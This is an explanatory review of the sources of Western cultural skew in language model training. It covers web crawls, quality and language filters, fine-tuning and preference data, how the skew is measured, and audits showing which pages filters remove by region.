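# Sources of Western cultural skew across the language model training pipeline

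## The training pipeline and the meaning of Western skew

A large language model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word. After further training, it can answer questions, give advice and tell stories to users almost anywhere in the world. But its answers reflect some cultures more than others. When researchers give widely used models questions from international values surveys, the answers resemble those of people in Finland or the Netherlands far more than those of people in Jordan or Ghana. When a dish or drink is missing from an Arabic sentence, models often fill the gap with a Western one.

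Western skew is the tendency of a model's outputs to be closer to the values, knowledge or entities (names, foods, places) of Western countries than to those of other populations. Researchers define the West differently. Some include all of Europe, North America and Australasia, some only Western Europe and North America, and some only English-speaking countries.

Developers build a language model in stages, and at each stage someone chooses web pages, example answers, or people to rate the output. Western skew could enter through any of these choices, and the remedy depends on which one. For example, hiring raters in Lagos may achieve little if the skew comes from the web text.

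### From web crawl to chat assistant

Training starts from a web crawl, an automatically collected copy of web pages. The best known is Common Crawl, a public archive. English made up 42.08% of one of its 2025 releases and Russian, the next most common language, 6.48%, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). The dominance of English is the obvious candidate cause of Western skew at this step, but language is only a rough guide to place, because journalists in Delhi and Lagos also write in English and many Arabic pages deal with Western subjects.

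Much of a crawl is spam, fragments or duplicates, so developers apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that score pages and discard the low scorers. A filter can favour Western text if its designers take a Western-leaning source as their standard of good writing. Many developers regard Wikipedia as among the best text available, but *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) compared six collections of Arabic training text and found Arabic Wikipedia the most Western-centric.

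The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and largest training stage. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The result is called a base model. A possible cause of skew at this stage is the mixture, meaning how much text from each language and place the developers include. Pretraining may also amplify an imbalance. If 60 of every 100 sentences about breakfast mention toast, a model that always outputs the most likely word will output toast every time.

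A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to do so on example prompts with example answers. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) ran language identification on two public fine-tuning collections and found that English made up 86.9% of the Tülu mix and 99.9% of UltraChat. For other languages, developers can translate English examples or pay native speakers to write new ones. Translation is cheaper, but it keeps the original subject matter, so an example in Swahili may still be about American tax returns. Both English examples and translated ones are therefore possible causes of Western skew at this step.

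The next stage is preference tuning, in which annotators compare or score a model's answers and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict the ratings and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the ratings directly. With either method, skew could come from who the annotators are. The Anthropic model studied in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was trained on feedback primarily from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Models can also serve as annotators. Three of the four preference-tuned chat models that Ryan and colleagues examined were trained on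 ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4, and any skew in GPT-4 could have passed into those ratings.

Many recent pipelines add fine-tuning on worked reasoning problems. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined one such public dataset, OpenThoughts, and found that most of it was mathematics. They are concerned that a model may lose cultural material from pretraining while it trains on text that contains almost none.

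### Values, knowledge and entities

Researchers use "cultural bias" to mean several things. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) defines Western bias as a default towards Western values, norms, entities and practices. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a review, describes papers that define the bias as lower performance on non-Western data, others that define it as output contradicting Arab values, and at least one that gives examples instead of a definition. Tracing the causes of bias requires separating these meanings.

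Skew in expressed values or opinions means that a model's answers to questions on topics such as the justifiability of abortion or respect for authority resemble those of Western survey respondents. Skew in knowledge means that a model answers questions about Western customs, history and daily life more accurately than questions about those of other places. Skew in entities means that a model assigns higher probability to Western names, dishes or cities where non-Western ones would fit as well or better.

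The terms used in the literature can mislead. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20 cultural tests by whether they treat culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics (how people act in a given situation) or bias (stereotypes). "Preference" here means shared moral and political attitudes, so it corresponds to values, not to a liking for Western food.

A cause of one kind of skew need not cause the others. If developers add a million pages of Nigerian recipes to the pretraining text, the model will probably name Nigerian dishes more readily, but the recipes contain nothing about how much deference older people deserve. If annotators reward advice that puts personal ambition ahead of family duty, that could shift the values in the model's answers without changing its ability to list the states of Nigeria.

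Some evidence suggests that the skews separate in practice. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested three open models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as whether a host in Indonesia should open a gift at once. When the prompt named no country, the models' free-written advice matched the documented local norm 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other countries. Naming the country cut that gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. Most of the gap therefore came from what the models assumed by default, since they could produce many of the other countries' norms when the prompt named the country. With the country named, the models also picked the right norm from two options more often (75.6% to 87.3%) than they wrote it in free-written advice (58.2% to 74.5%).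 That difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing alone earns 50% on a two-option question.

Entity skew can also arise without fine-tuning or annotators. Naous and colleagues built simple models that only count sequences of up to four words in each of their Arabic text collections. These models still gave Western entities high scores in sentences about Arab life, and the scores varied by collection. Since word frequencies alone can produce this preference, it is weak evidence about where a model's answers on divorce or democracy come from.

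### How researchers measure the skew

The World Values Survey measures attitudes toward religion, family, trust, politics and similar matters in large representative samples from some 120 countries and territories. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its items to draw a cultural map of the world. Eight cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are indices of post-materialist priorities and autonomy. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, reduces the ten responses to two coordinates. The horizontal axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, well-being), and the vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. A model that answers the same questions gets a position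 on the map, and its straight-line distance to each country is the measure of skew.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told each model to answer as an average human being and, for all but GPT-3, averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction. All five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models consistently leaned towards self-expression, but their positions on the traditional–secular axis varied. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, some of them Chinese. Every model that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in the self-expression half, though the exact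 positions were quite noisy. The map itself is also coarse, since its two coordinates capture 39% of the variation in people's answers.

Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. The Anthropic model they tested gave answers most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

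The comparison rests on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their midpoint. For distributions P and Q with midpoint M = ½(P + Q),

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) · log₂[P(i) / M(i)].

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The similarity score is 1 minus the divergence, averaged over questions.

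In an example question with two options, a model answers 70/30, country A answers 80/20 and country B answers 40/60. The midpoint between the model and country A is 75/25. The model's term is 0.7·log₂(0.7/0.75) + 0.3·log₂(0.3/0.25) = 0.0092, and country A's term is 0.8·log₂(0.8/0.75) + 0.2·log₂(0.2/0.25) = 0.0101. The divergence is their average, 0.0097, which gives a similarity of 0.990. For country B, the midpoint is 55/45, the terms are 0.0681 and 0.0652, the divergence is 0.0667 and the similarity is 0.933. The model is closer to A, but the similar scores can obscure how much further it is from B.

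Part of that is convention. Durmus and colleagues specify the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which *CultureBank* (2024), following their procedure, defines as the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Ryan and colleagues instead describe the score as 1 minus the divergence. With the square root, country A scores 0.902 and country B scores 0.742 in the same example. Both versions rank countries the same way on a single question, but their scores are not comparable, and averages over many questions can produce different rankings.

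The model's confidence also affects the measured gap between countries. If the model answered 100/0 instead of 70/30, its divergence-based similarity would be 0.892 with A and 0.604 with B, and the gap would grow from 0.057 to 0.288 although the model still favoured the same option. Durmus and colleagues note that models after RLHF tend to spread their probability less evenly than pretrained ones. A comparison of a model before and after tuning can therefore show a wider gap partly because the answers became more extreme.

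For their entity test, Naous and colleagues took real Arabic posts from Twitter/X, removed a name, dish, drink or place, and compared the probabilities that models gave to Arab and Western candidates for the gap. One post describes night prayers and a moving recitation of the Quran, with the name of the mosque removed. The score is the percentage of all possible Arab-Western pairs in which the Western candidate gets the higher probability. Across 16 models trained on Arabic, average scores on posts with an explicitly Arab setting ran from about 40% to 65%. A score of 50% means that each side wins half the pairs, but in a sentence about a mosque the right score is close to zero. A score of 50% therefore shows a failure to respond to the setting more clearly than it shows an active bias towards the West.

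### What would count as a cause

Tao et al. and Durmus et al. established the skew but did little to test its source. Tao et al. wrote that it may come from their English prompts, a skewed training corpus or the values of a development team based in the United States. Durmus et al. thought the likely cause was English training data and English-language feedback, based on what they knew about the model's training. They also ran one small check, varying the amount of RLHF, and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. But the feedback always came from the same mostly North American pool, so the check did not test whether the annotators' origin matters.

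Other authors tend to state guesses of this kind more firmly when they repeat them. Nguyen and Ahmad write that Tao's team attributed the clustering to the composition of the training data, which is firmer than the original wording. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) says that research on bias generally assumes models inherit it from pretraining data, and disputes this for geopolitical bias. As late as April 2026, an audit of individualism in chat models, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), offered training text, raters' origins and user feedback as plausible explanations without testing any of them.

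To call one ingredient a source of the skew is to make a claim about how the skew would change if that ingredient changed and the rest did not. Let S(x, z) be the skew on some measure, where x is the ingredient and z is everything else about the model. The effect of replacing x with x′ is then S(x′, z) − S(x, z). "English dominance causes the skew" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies x′, such as the same quantity of text with half the English replaced by Arabic. The effect may differ between values, knowledge and entities, because each has its own S. It may also depend on z, in which case the effects of changing each ingredient separately need not add up to the effect of changing them all together.

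Holding z fixed is the hard part. A confounder is a second difference between the things compared that could explain the result instead of the suspected cause. The available kinds of evidence differ mainly in how many confounders they fail to rule out, and the table ranks these kinds from nearest to the counterfactual to furthest from it.

| Kind of evidence | What stays the same | What can still mislead |
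|---|---|---|
| Training runs that change one ingredient, such as the pretraining text or the language of the fine-tuning examples | Everything else, if the researchers manage it | Side effects of the swap, such as weaker English |
| One model before and after fine-tuning | The base model and all its pretraining | Tuning changes topics, language, raters and confidence together |
| Tracing an output back to training passages | The model | Nobody has retrained the model without those passages |
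| Finished models from different countries | The test questions | The models differ in text, size and tuning all at once |
| Audits of filters and comparisons of annotators' ratings | The pages or answers under judgement | They show a change in the data, with no model trained on it |
| Counts of training text | Nothing | They involve no model behaviour |

The most informative design in the top row is a crossed design, which combines every version of one ingredient with every version of another, such as two base models with two fine-tuning sets. Researchers can then separate the effect of each ingredient and see whether one effect depends on the other. These experiments require training many models from known ingredients, and the makers of the largest systems do not publish their training data, so the experiments are mostly limited to small open models.

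## Counts of training text by language, place and cultural content

Most explanations of Western skew start from a count of training text, usually by language. But a page also has a place of publication and a subject. An English-language BBC article about a Nigerian election, for example, has a British publisher and a Nigerian subject.

### Language

Common Crawl counts languages by using an automatic detector to identify the main language of each HTML page. English accounts for about 42% of pages, while some languages with tens of millions of speakers have almost none. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages with under 0.1% of pages each. The report is machine-generated and copies its shares from Common Crawl's statistics for a 2026 crawl. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127%, or one page in roughly 7,900.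 Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. The 1.7 billion in the title is much less reliable than these shares, because the report traced speaker numbers for only seven of the languages.

The shares also contain detection errors. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test of language detectors on web text, gives the example of an English passage about Nigerian states that a detector labelled as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. A few such mistakes can badly distort the count for a language with very few pages.

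It is unclear how closely the crawl reflects the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) puts it at about 20% of web pages, just ahead of Chinese at 19%, though some of its figures are computed, not measured. Part of the disagreement may come from multilingual sites, which OBDILCI estimates at 15% of the total, with an average of five languages each. The crawl is also not a random sample. It grew from a list of starting addresses that contributors supplied in 2008, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

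Developers then add to the imbalance when they select training data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite published figures of 92.65% English for GPT-3's training mixture and 89.7% for Llama 2's. Both models are old, and shares of a training mixture are not strictly comparable with shares of pages. Still, the figures are about double English's share of the crawl, so much of the English dominance in those models probably came from the developers' selection.

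### Place of publication and place of subject

The ending of a page's web address is the simplest clue to where the page comes from. According to Common Crawl's table, European endings accounted for 29.7% of pages in early 2026, Asian 8.9%, South American 3.0%, North American 1.6%, Oceanian 1.5% and African 0.6%. These figures are a poor measure of the West's share. The European total includes Russia's .ru, which has more pages than Germany's .de. North America's share is low because most American sites use .com, and the 45% of pages with .com or .net addresses could come from anywhere.

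The crawl has become less concentrated over time. In 2015, .com and .net accounted for 76% of pages, Asian domain endings for 0.8% and African ones for 0.2%. But some of the change reflects the crawler rather than the web. The share of .uk pages fell from 1.75% in 2022 to 0.77% in 2023, then rose to 2.09% in 2024, which is too large and fast a swing to reflect changes in British publishing.

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues published an early audit of where training text comes from. They examined C4, a cleaned English extract of Common Crawl, and found that it leaned towards Wikipedia, patents and US news, according to the summary in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified publishers directly by matching a list of state media outlets against FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open pretraining corpora.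 It recovered 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. The method works even for .com addresses because each outlet's country is already known. But state media are a small and unusual part of the web, and the method does not extend to the millions of sites that nobody has listed. Many corpora cannot be matched this way because, as *MAPLE* (2026) points out, the evidence in the address is lost when developers reduce pages to plain text.

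The broadest recent audits of the places that text is about cover image captions, not the documents that language models mostly train on. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) searched for place names in the captions of Re-LAION2B-en, a large English collection, and found that 15 countries accounted for 77% of the captions that named a location. A country's count also correlated strongly with its GDP (a correlation of 0.84). *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that the United States ranked first in four English-language or mixed collections, with 14% to 21% of the captions whose location it could identify. Iceland ranked first in a fifth, CC12M, with 10%. This is probably due to repeated content or some quirk of collection, either of which can easily distort such rankings.

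Sahu and colleagues produced comparable figures for CulturaX, a cleaned multilingual web corpus used for pretraining, by having a model label the country each cultural document was about. Among English documents with a country label, 18.1% were about the United States, 8.3% India, 4.5% the United Kingdom, 4.4% Australia and 3.4% Canada. The four Western countries in the top five account for about 30%. Documents in languages with one main home country were more concentrated on that country, and 74% of the Portuguese documents were about Brazil and 73% of the Amharic ones about Ethiopia.

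### Cultural content from pretraining to reasoning data

A page of calculus exercises in French adds to the count of French text but teaches a model nothing about France. To count cultural content directly, Sahu and colleagues used Cohere's Command A model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. Four labels come from AlKhamissi and colleagues' division of culture into knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias. A fifth, "general culture", covers looser references, such as a wedding budget in rupees. Requests for translation also count, so 95% of translation items received a cultural label. The table gives the share of items with any of the five labels in the main training datasets and in ShareLM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

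| Dataset | Use | Items labelled | Languages | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 80 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.51 million | 114 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 61,900 | 64 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 110,000 | 32 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | 134,000 | 109 | 68.0% |
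| PRISM | Preference tuning | 8,010 | 11 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Record of user conversations | 2.91 million | 103 | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues call the drop across the first four rows a culture funnel. Much of the drop comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics makes up less than 0.1% of the CulturaX sample, 42% of Dolci and 89% of OpenThoughts, and mathematics problems rarely mention festivals or family customs. Code and science together grow from 1.4% of the CulturaX sample to 17% of Dolci, and in both datasets they have even lower cultural shares than mathematics.

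The figures for each domain allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the different mix of domains. If CulturaX kept its own cultural share within every domain but had Dolci's mix, its overall share would drop from 65% to about 35%. If Dolci kept its own shares but had CulturaX's mix, its overall share would rise from 12% to about 26%. The mix therefore explains between 14 and 30 points of the 53-point gap, depending on the direction of the calculation, though the upper figure depends on only 606 mathematics documents in CulturaX. The rest of the gap comes from Dolci's lower cultural shares within domains. In the humanities and arts, for example, the share is 88% in CulturaX and 49% in Dolci, and in the social sciences it is 87% and 39%.

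Some of that second fall may be an artefact. The researchers labelled whole documents in CulturaX but only the users' prompts in the later datasets, and a long web page has many more chances to mention something cultural than a one-line question. They reasoned that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, but a prompt with no cultural reference can get one too. For instance, a request for a story about a family dinner may name no country, yet the example answer may have the family carving a turkey. Such examples could teach a model a Western default, and labelling only the prompts would miss them.

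Prompt-only labelling cannot fully explain the low cultural content of the popular post-training sets, because the Aya Dataset was labelled the same way and reached 68%, above the pretraining text. Its prompts came from a large multilingual community of contributors. PRISM, which is also crowdsourced, reached 50%. Low cultural content therefore results from how developers assembled the popular sets, and fine-tuning does not require it. But both crowdsourced sets are far smaller than Dolci.

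The decline is also less steady than the researchers describe. UltraFeedback has a higher overall share of cultural data than Dolci, 18% against 12%, mainly because only 4% of UltraFeedback is mathematics. The researchers write that it contains even less cultural data than Dolci, which is true of the number of items and of the share in seven of the eleven domains. The four datasets also come from separate projects, so they do not show how any one model's training data changed.

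The 65% cultural share for CulturaX depends on how the researchers sampled it. They drew 100,000 English documents and 10,000 for each other language, so English makes up only about a ninth of the sample, which is far more balanced across languages than a real crawl. The cultural share rises at first as other languages are added to the English documents, which suggests that it would be somewhat lower in a sample with natural proportions. The 12% for Dolci is probably also too high for the full dataset, because the researchers left out some of the code and tool-use data on the grounds that it lacks cultural content.

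The model's cultural labels were much less reliable than its country labels. Three native speakers in each of seven language groups labelled 100 prompts from the Aya Dataset, and the researchers compared the model's choices with the majority view using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the cultural label, alpha ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, with English at 0.27. The human annotators did not agree much better with one another (0.24 to 0.57), so the low scores are at least partly due to the concept itself. For country labels, alpha was 0.85 or above in every language except Korean. Errors on this scale are very unlikely to turn a true 1% into 65%, but they are a good reason not to read much into the six-point difference between Dolci and UltraFeedback.

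Adding languages to a dataset has a limited effect on its share of cultural content. When Sahu and colleagues added languages one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, this share soon levelled off while the number of distinct places kept growing. Dolci covers more languages than the CulturaX sample but has less than a fifth of its cultural share. Adding languages therefore mostly adds places, and only if the text is original rather than translated.

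### The amount of culture and its tilt

The share of cultural content can fall without that content becoming more Western. If the share falls from 65% to 12% but half of the cultural items still concern the West, the balance is unchanged, although places that were already rare may now have too few examples for a model to learn much about them. Sahu and colleagues' country labels show no sign of a shift towards the West between pretraining and fine-tuning. India is the most frequent country in both CulturaX and Dolci, and the United States and China are in both top tens. India's lead in CulturaX is probably due partly to the sampling, which gave each of India's many written languages the same allotment as German or Japanese.

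Nayeem and Rafiei directly measured one narrow kind of skew, the preference for American over British English. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as alternative spellings or different words for the same object, and calculated what fraction of the occurrences were American. In C4, the American share was 75% for spelling pairs and 67% for vocabulary pairs. American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora they examined and in all 21 post-training datasets. In the post-training data, the American share was 76% overall and 81% in the data for preferences, reward models and safety. The pretraining figures separate spelling from vocabulary and the post-training figures combine them, so a difference of a few points between the stages means little, but the results do show that the American lean persists in post-training data. Spelling is a weak proxy for culture,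 since a recipe for jollof rice can use American spelling. The study also compares two Western varieties of English rather than the West with the rest of the world, although schools and newspapers in India and Nigeria largely follow British conventions, which are underrepresented in this data.

### A training test of the labels

These counts describe what a model could learn from. How much it learns also depends on the order of training, on repetition and on what later stages overwrite. Sahu and colleagues ran two relevant training experiments with Tiny Aya, a multilingual model of 3.35 billion parameters, and a version of Dolci that they had partly translated into 66 other languages.

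In the first, they trained the finished chat model further on only the 15% of examples with a cultural label. Its accuracy rose only from 70.8% to 71.0% on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country. Its score fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, which tests everyday knowledge about different countries and regions, and by 5 points on a mathematics test.

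The second experiment trained two models from the base model on the whole dataset, one with the labels written into the examples and one without. The labels came between the prompt and the answer, and the researchers left them off half the prompts so that the model would learn to manage without them. With the labels, NormAd accuracy rose from 65.4% to 73.4%, while BLEnD fell by a point. The NormAd gain was smallest in Africa (5.1 points) and largest in the Asia-Pacific region (11.4), and Europe's lead over Africa grew slightly, from 10.0 to 11.4 points. When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, the labels lowered the NormAd score from 68.6% to 64.7%. Perhaps the labels work as a short reasoning step, which would make them redundant once the model reasons at length. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. But both models trained on the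 same examples, with the same cultural share, so a count of those examples could not have predicted the eight-point difference between them.

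## Audits of the filters that select web text

Counts of a finished corpus combine the imbalance already on the web with the imbalance that developers add when they select pages from it. An audit of a filter isolates the second. Researchers run the filter on pages whose origin they know and record which ones it removes.

### How a quality filter works

The filter that OpenAI built for GPT-3 in 2020 is the best-known example. The developers first chose reference text that they considered good: Wikipedia, books and web pages that had proved popular on the forum Reddit. They then trained a classifier to tell this reference text from a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier computes

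P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σ wⱼcⱼ.

Here cⱼ is how often word or short phrase j occurs on the page, and training sets the weights wⱼ and the constant b. Words more typical of the reference text tend to get positive weights, and words more typical of the random pages tend to get negative ones. In the last step, some teams discard every page that scores below a cutoff, while OpenAI sampled pages so that those with lower scores were less likely to be included.

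The classifier learns whatever separates the reference text from an average web page, including subject matter and place names as well as style, because no one defines good writing for it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) lists the most common sites in OpenWebText, an open copy of OpenAI's Reddit-based collection. The top ten are all British, American or Canadian, led by the BBC and the Guardian. A page that resembles their coverage will probably score well.

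Developers also use perplexity filters, for which they train a small language model on Wikipedia and keep the pages whose wording it predicts well. Rule-based filters, such as those DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, discard pages that are too short, are too repetitive or contain too few common English words like "the" and "of". More recently, developers have asked large language models to rate pages against a written definition of quality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* lists this approach alongside perplexity filters and small classifiers.

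Any of these filters changes the mix of pages if it passes some groups more often than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 pages are Western, and that a filter passes half of the Western pages and a quarter of the others. That leaves 40 Western pages and 5 others, so the Western share rises to 89%. The ratio of Western to other pages after filtering is the ratio before filtering multiplied by the ratio of the two pass rates, here 4 × 2 = 8. A second filter with the same pass rates would raise the ratio to 16, or 94% Western. The change in the mix depends only on the relative pass rates, so a strict filter that passes 10% of one group and 5% of the other has the same effect as a lenient one that passes 100% and 50%.

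### The GPT-3 filter and American school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's published description. Their version correctly classified 92% of held-out text as reference or random. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 high school newspapers in the United States. School newspapers suit this audit because they share a genre and each school's ZIP code links it to census data.

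The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Each association was modest but held when the researchers controlled for the others. An average score one percentage point higher was associated with a 17-point higher share of adults with degrees, a 14-point higher share of urban residents or a doubling of home values. Together, the regression's coefficients imply that a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees would score about 9 points higher than one in a wholly rural county where 20% do.

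All the school and neighbourhood variables together explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. Much of the rest may come from what the students wrote about. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion articles, topic, length and choice of pronouns explained 34% of the variation in scores. Articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that didn't.

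The score also had little connection with other standards of quality. Articles from news outlets that fact-checkers consider unreliable scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. Gururangan and colleagues also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and found that the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored high, while those about whether to travel in a group, which invite personal stories, scored low.

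These results show a skew within the United States, between richer and poorer or urban and rural Americans. The same mechanism could plausibly affect writing from other countries, but researchers would need pages from those countries to test this. For example, a filter that gives low scores to first-person writing about food and holidays might remove a Ghanaian student's account of a family funeral along with an Ohio student's column about Christmas.

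### Removal rates by region

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared regions using the pages on which website owners describe themselves. The researchers found 10.3 million sites with an "about" page in Common Crawl, extracted the place names with software and labelled each site with the country it mentioned most. This gave a country for 63% of sites, whereas country domains such as .uk would have covered only 10%. When they checked 200 "about" pages by hand, 79% of the sites with a country label did come from that country. The errors probably make regions look more alike than they are.

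The researchers then took one other page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it. Four were quality classifiers that differed only in their reference text, and one of these used GPT-3's mixture. The others were a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, the Gopher rules and four language detectors.

Several of the filters tended to give low scores to pages from Asia. CLD2, a language detector used to build an open corpus called the Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from each of Northern America, Northern Europe and Western Europe. They also removed 26% of pages from Central Asia, so removal rates were not higher for every non-Western region.

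Language detectors can treat English pages differently by region because foreign names count as evidence against English. A detector estimates the probability that a page is in English from its words and sequences of letters, and developers keep pages above a cutoff. The cutoff was 0.5 for Meta's first Llama model and 0.99, with a different detector, for the C4 corpus. An English account of a wedding in Chengdu, full of Chinese names in Latin letters, can therefore score lower than an account of a wedding in Leeds. Lucy and colleagues read the paragraphs that detectors had rejected and found English text with foreign names of people, places and products, as well as bilingual pages, some with a translation beside the English. Developers usually apply the detector to the whole document, so when they reject a bilingual page, they also lose its English paragraphs.

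AboutMe probably understates this loss. Lucy and colleagues started with pages that one detector had already scored above 0.5 for English, so the audit left out the most badly misjudged pages.

Some of the regional gap comes from subject matter. About 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to one cluster about product quality and equipment, which scored low on many filters. Lucy and colleagues ran regressions that included topic, region, page length, whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation, and whether the country was mainly English-speaking. Topic mattered more than region, especially for the quality classifiers. But even with these controls, pages from Asia scored lower than those from any other continent on all four language detectors. A country's GDP had no significant relationship with its scores.

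Filters that use the same reference text can remove different topics. Across topics, scores from the Wikipedia perplexity filter correlated only weakly with scores from the classifier trained on Wikipedia (0.38). They correlated much more strongly with scores from a language detector (0.86), perhaps because lists of product names are hard to predict and look less like English.

Controlling for topic shows whether a filter treats similar pages alike, but pages removed because of their topic are still missing from the training data. Topic matters more for judging how much cultural content is lost. For example, a catalogue of industrial pumps from Shenzhen contains little about Chinese family life, so a model may lose nothing relevant when a filter removes it.

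CLD2 also has a smaller effect than the figure of 2.4 suggests, because it removed only about 5% of all pages in this test. If it removed 5% of Western pages and 12% of others, a pool with 80% Western pages would become 81% Western. Lucy and colleagues tested the filters one at a time, but developers apply several in sequence. Small effects could add up, or the filters could mostly remove the same pages.

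### Ratings by a language model

Newer filters often use a language model's judgement instead of the reference text. For *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 pairs of texts and asked which had the better writing style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value, or required more expertise. They turned the answers into a score s for each text, where the probability of choosing text B over text A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_B − s_A))), and trained a small model to predict the scores. To select training data, they sampled documents with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), which keeps only the top-scoring documents when τ is near zero and includes more low-scoring ones as τ increases.

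Wettig and colleagues applied the method to the AboutMe pages with τ = 2 and kept 10% of them, so a region that the selection neither favours nor disfavours would keep 10% of its pages. They found the results slightly more balanced than those of the older filters, with weaker trends by geography than by topic or occupation. The table compares some of their figures with those for the Gopher rules. Its last two columns show the pass-rate calculation for a pool that is 80% Western, assuming that all Western pages pass at the Northern European rate and all others at the East Asian rate.

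| Filter | Northern European pages kept | East Asian pages kept | Ratio | Western share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher rules | 74% | 69% | 1.07 | 81% |
| QuRating, writing style | 11% | 8% | 1.38 | 85% |
| QuRating, educational value | 10% | 8% | 1.25 | 83% |
| QuRating, facts and trivia | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 80% |

QuRating's regional differences look small because it keeps so few pages from any region. In relative terms, two of its three criteria in the table would change the regional mix more than the Gopher rules would. The ratios are rough because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages. For educational value, the ratio could be anything from about 1.1 to 1.4.

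The regions a filter favours depend on its selection criterion. Selection for writing style slightly favoured European websites, while selection for facts and trivia kept a larger share of pages from Central Asia (13%) than from North America (10%). Selection for required expertise kept 11% of East Asian pages and 10% of North American ones. Wettig and colleagues also found that the differences between regions, topics and occupations became far larger when they kept only the highest-scoring pages. Part of the balance they report therefore comes from the deliberate randomness in their selection, and a developer who applied a strict cutoff to the same scores would lose it.

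GPT-3.5's judgements also favoured English. Wettig and colleagues had told it to ignore a text's language, but English Wikipedia articles still tended to score higher than those in other languages. A developer who used these scores on a multilingual corpus could therefore increase the share of English unintentionally.

None of these audits measured the cultural skew of a model trained on the filtered text. Wettig and colleagues trained models on their selections but tested them on reading, common sense and general knowledge. The number of pages removed is a poor guide to the effect on a model's values or cultural knowledge, because a filter may remove a third of a region's pages with little effect if the remaining pages cover the same topics. Removing a few hundred pages may matter a great deal if no others describe a local custom.

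### The parallel in image captions

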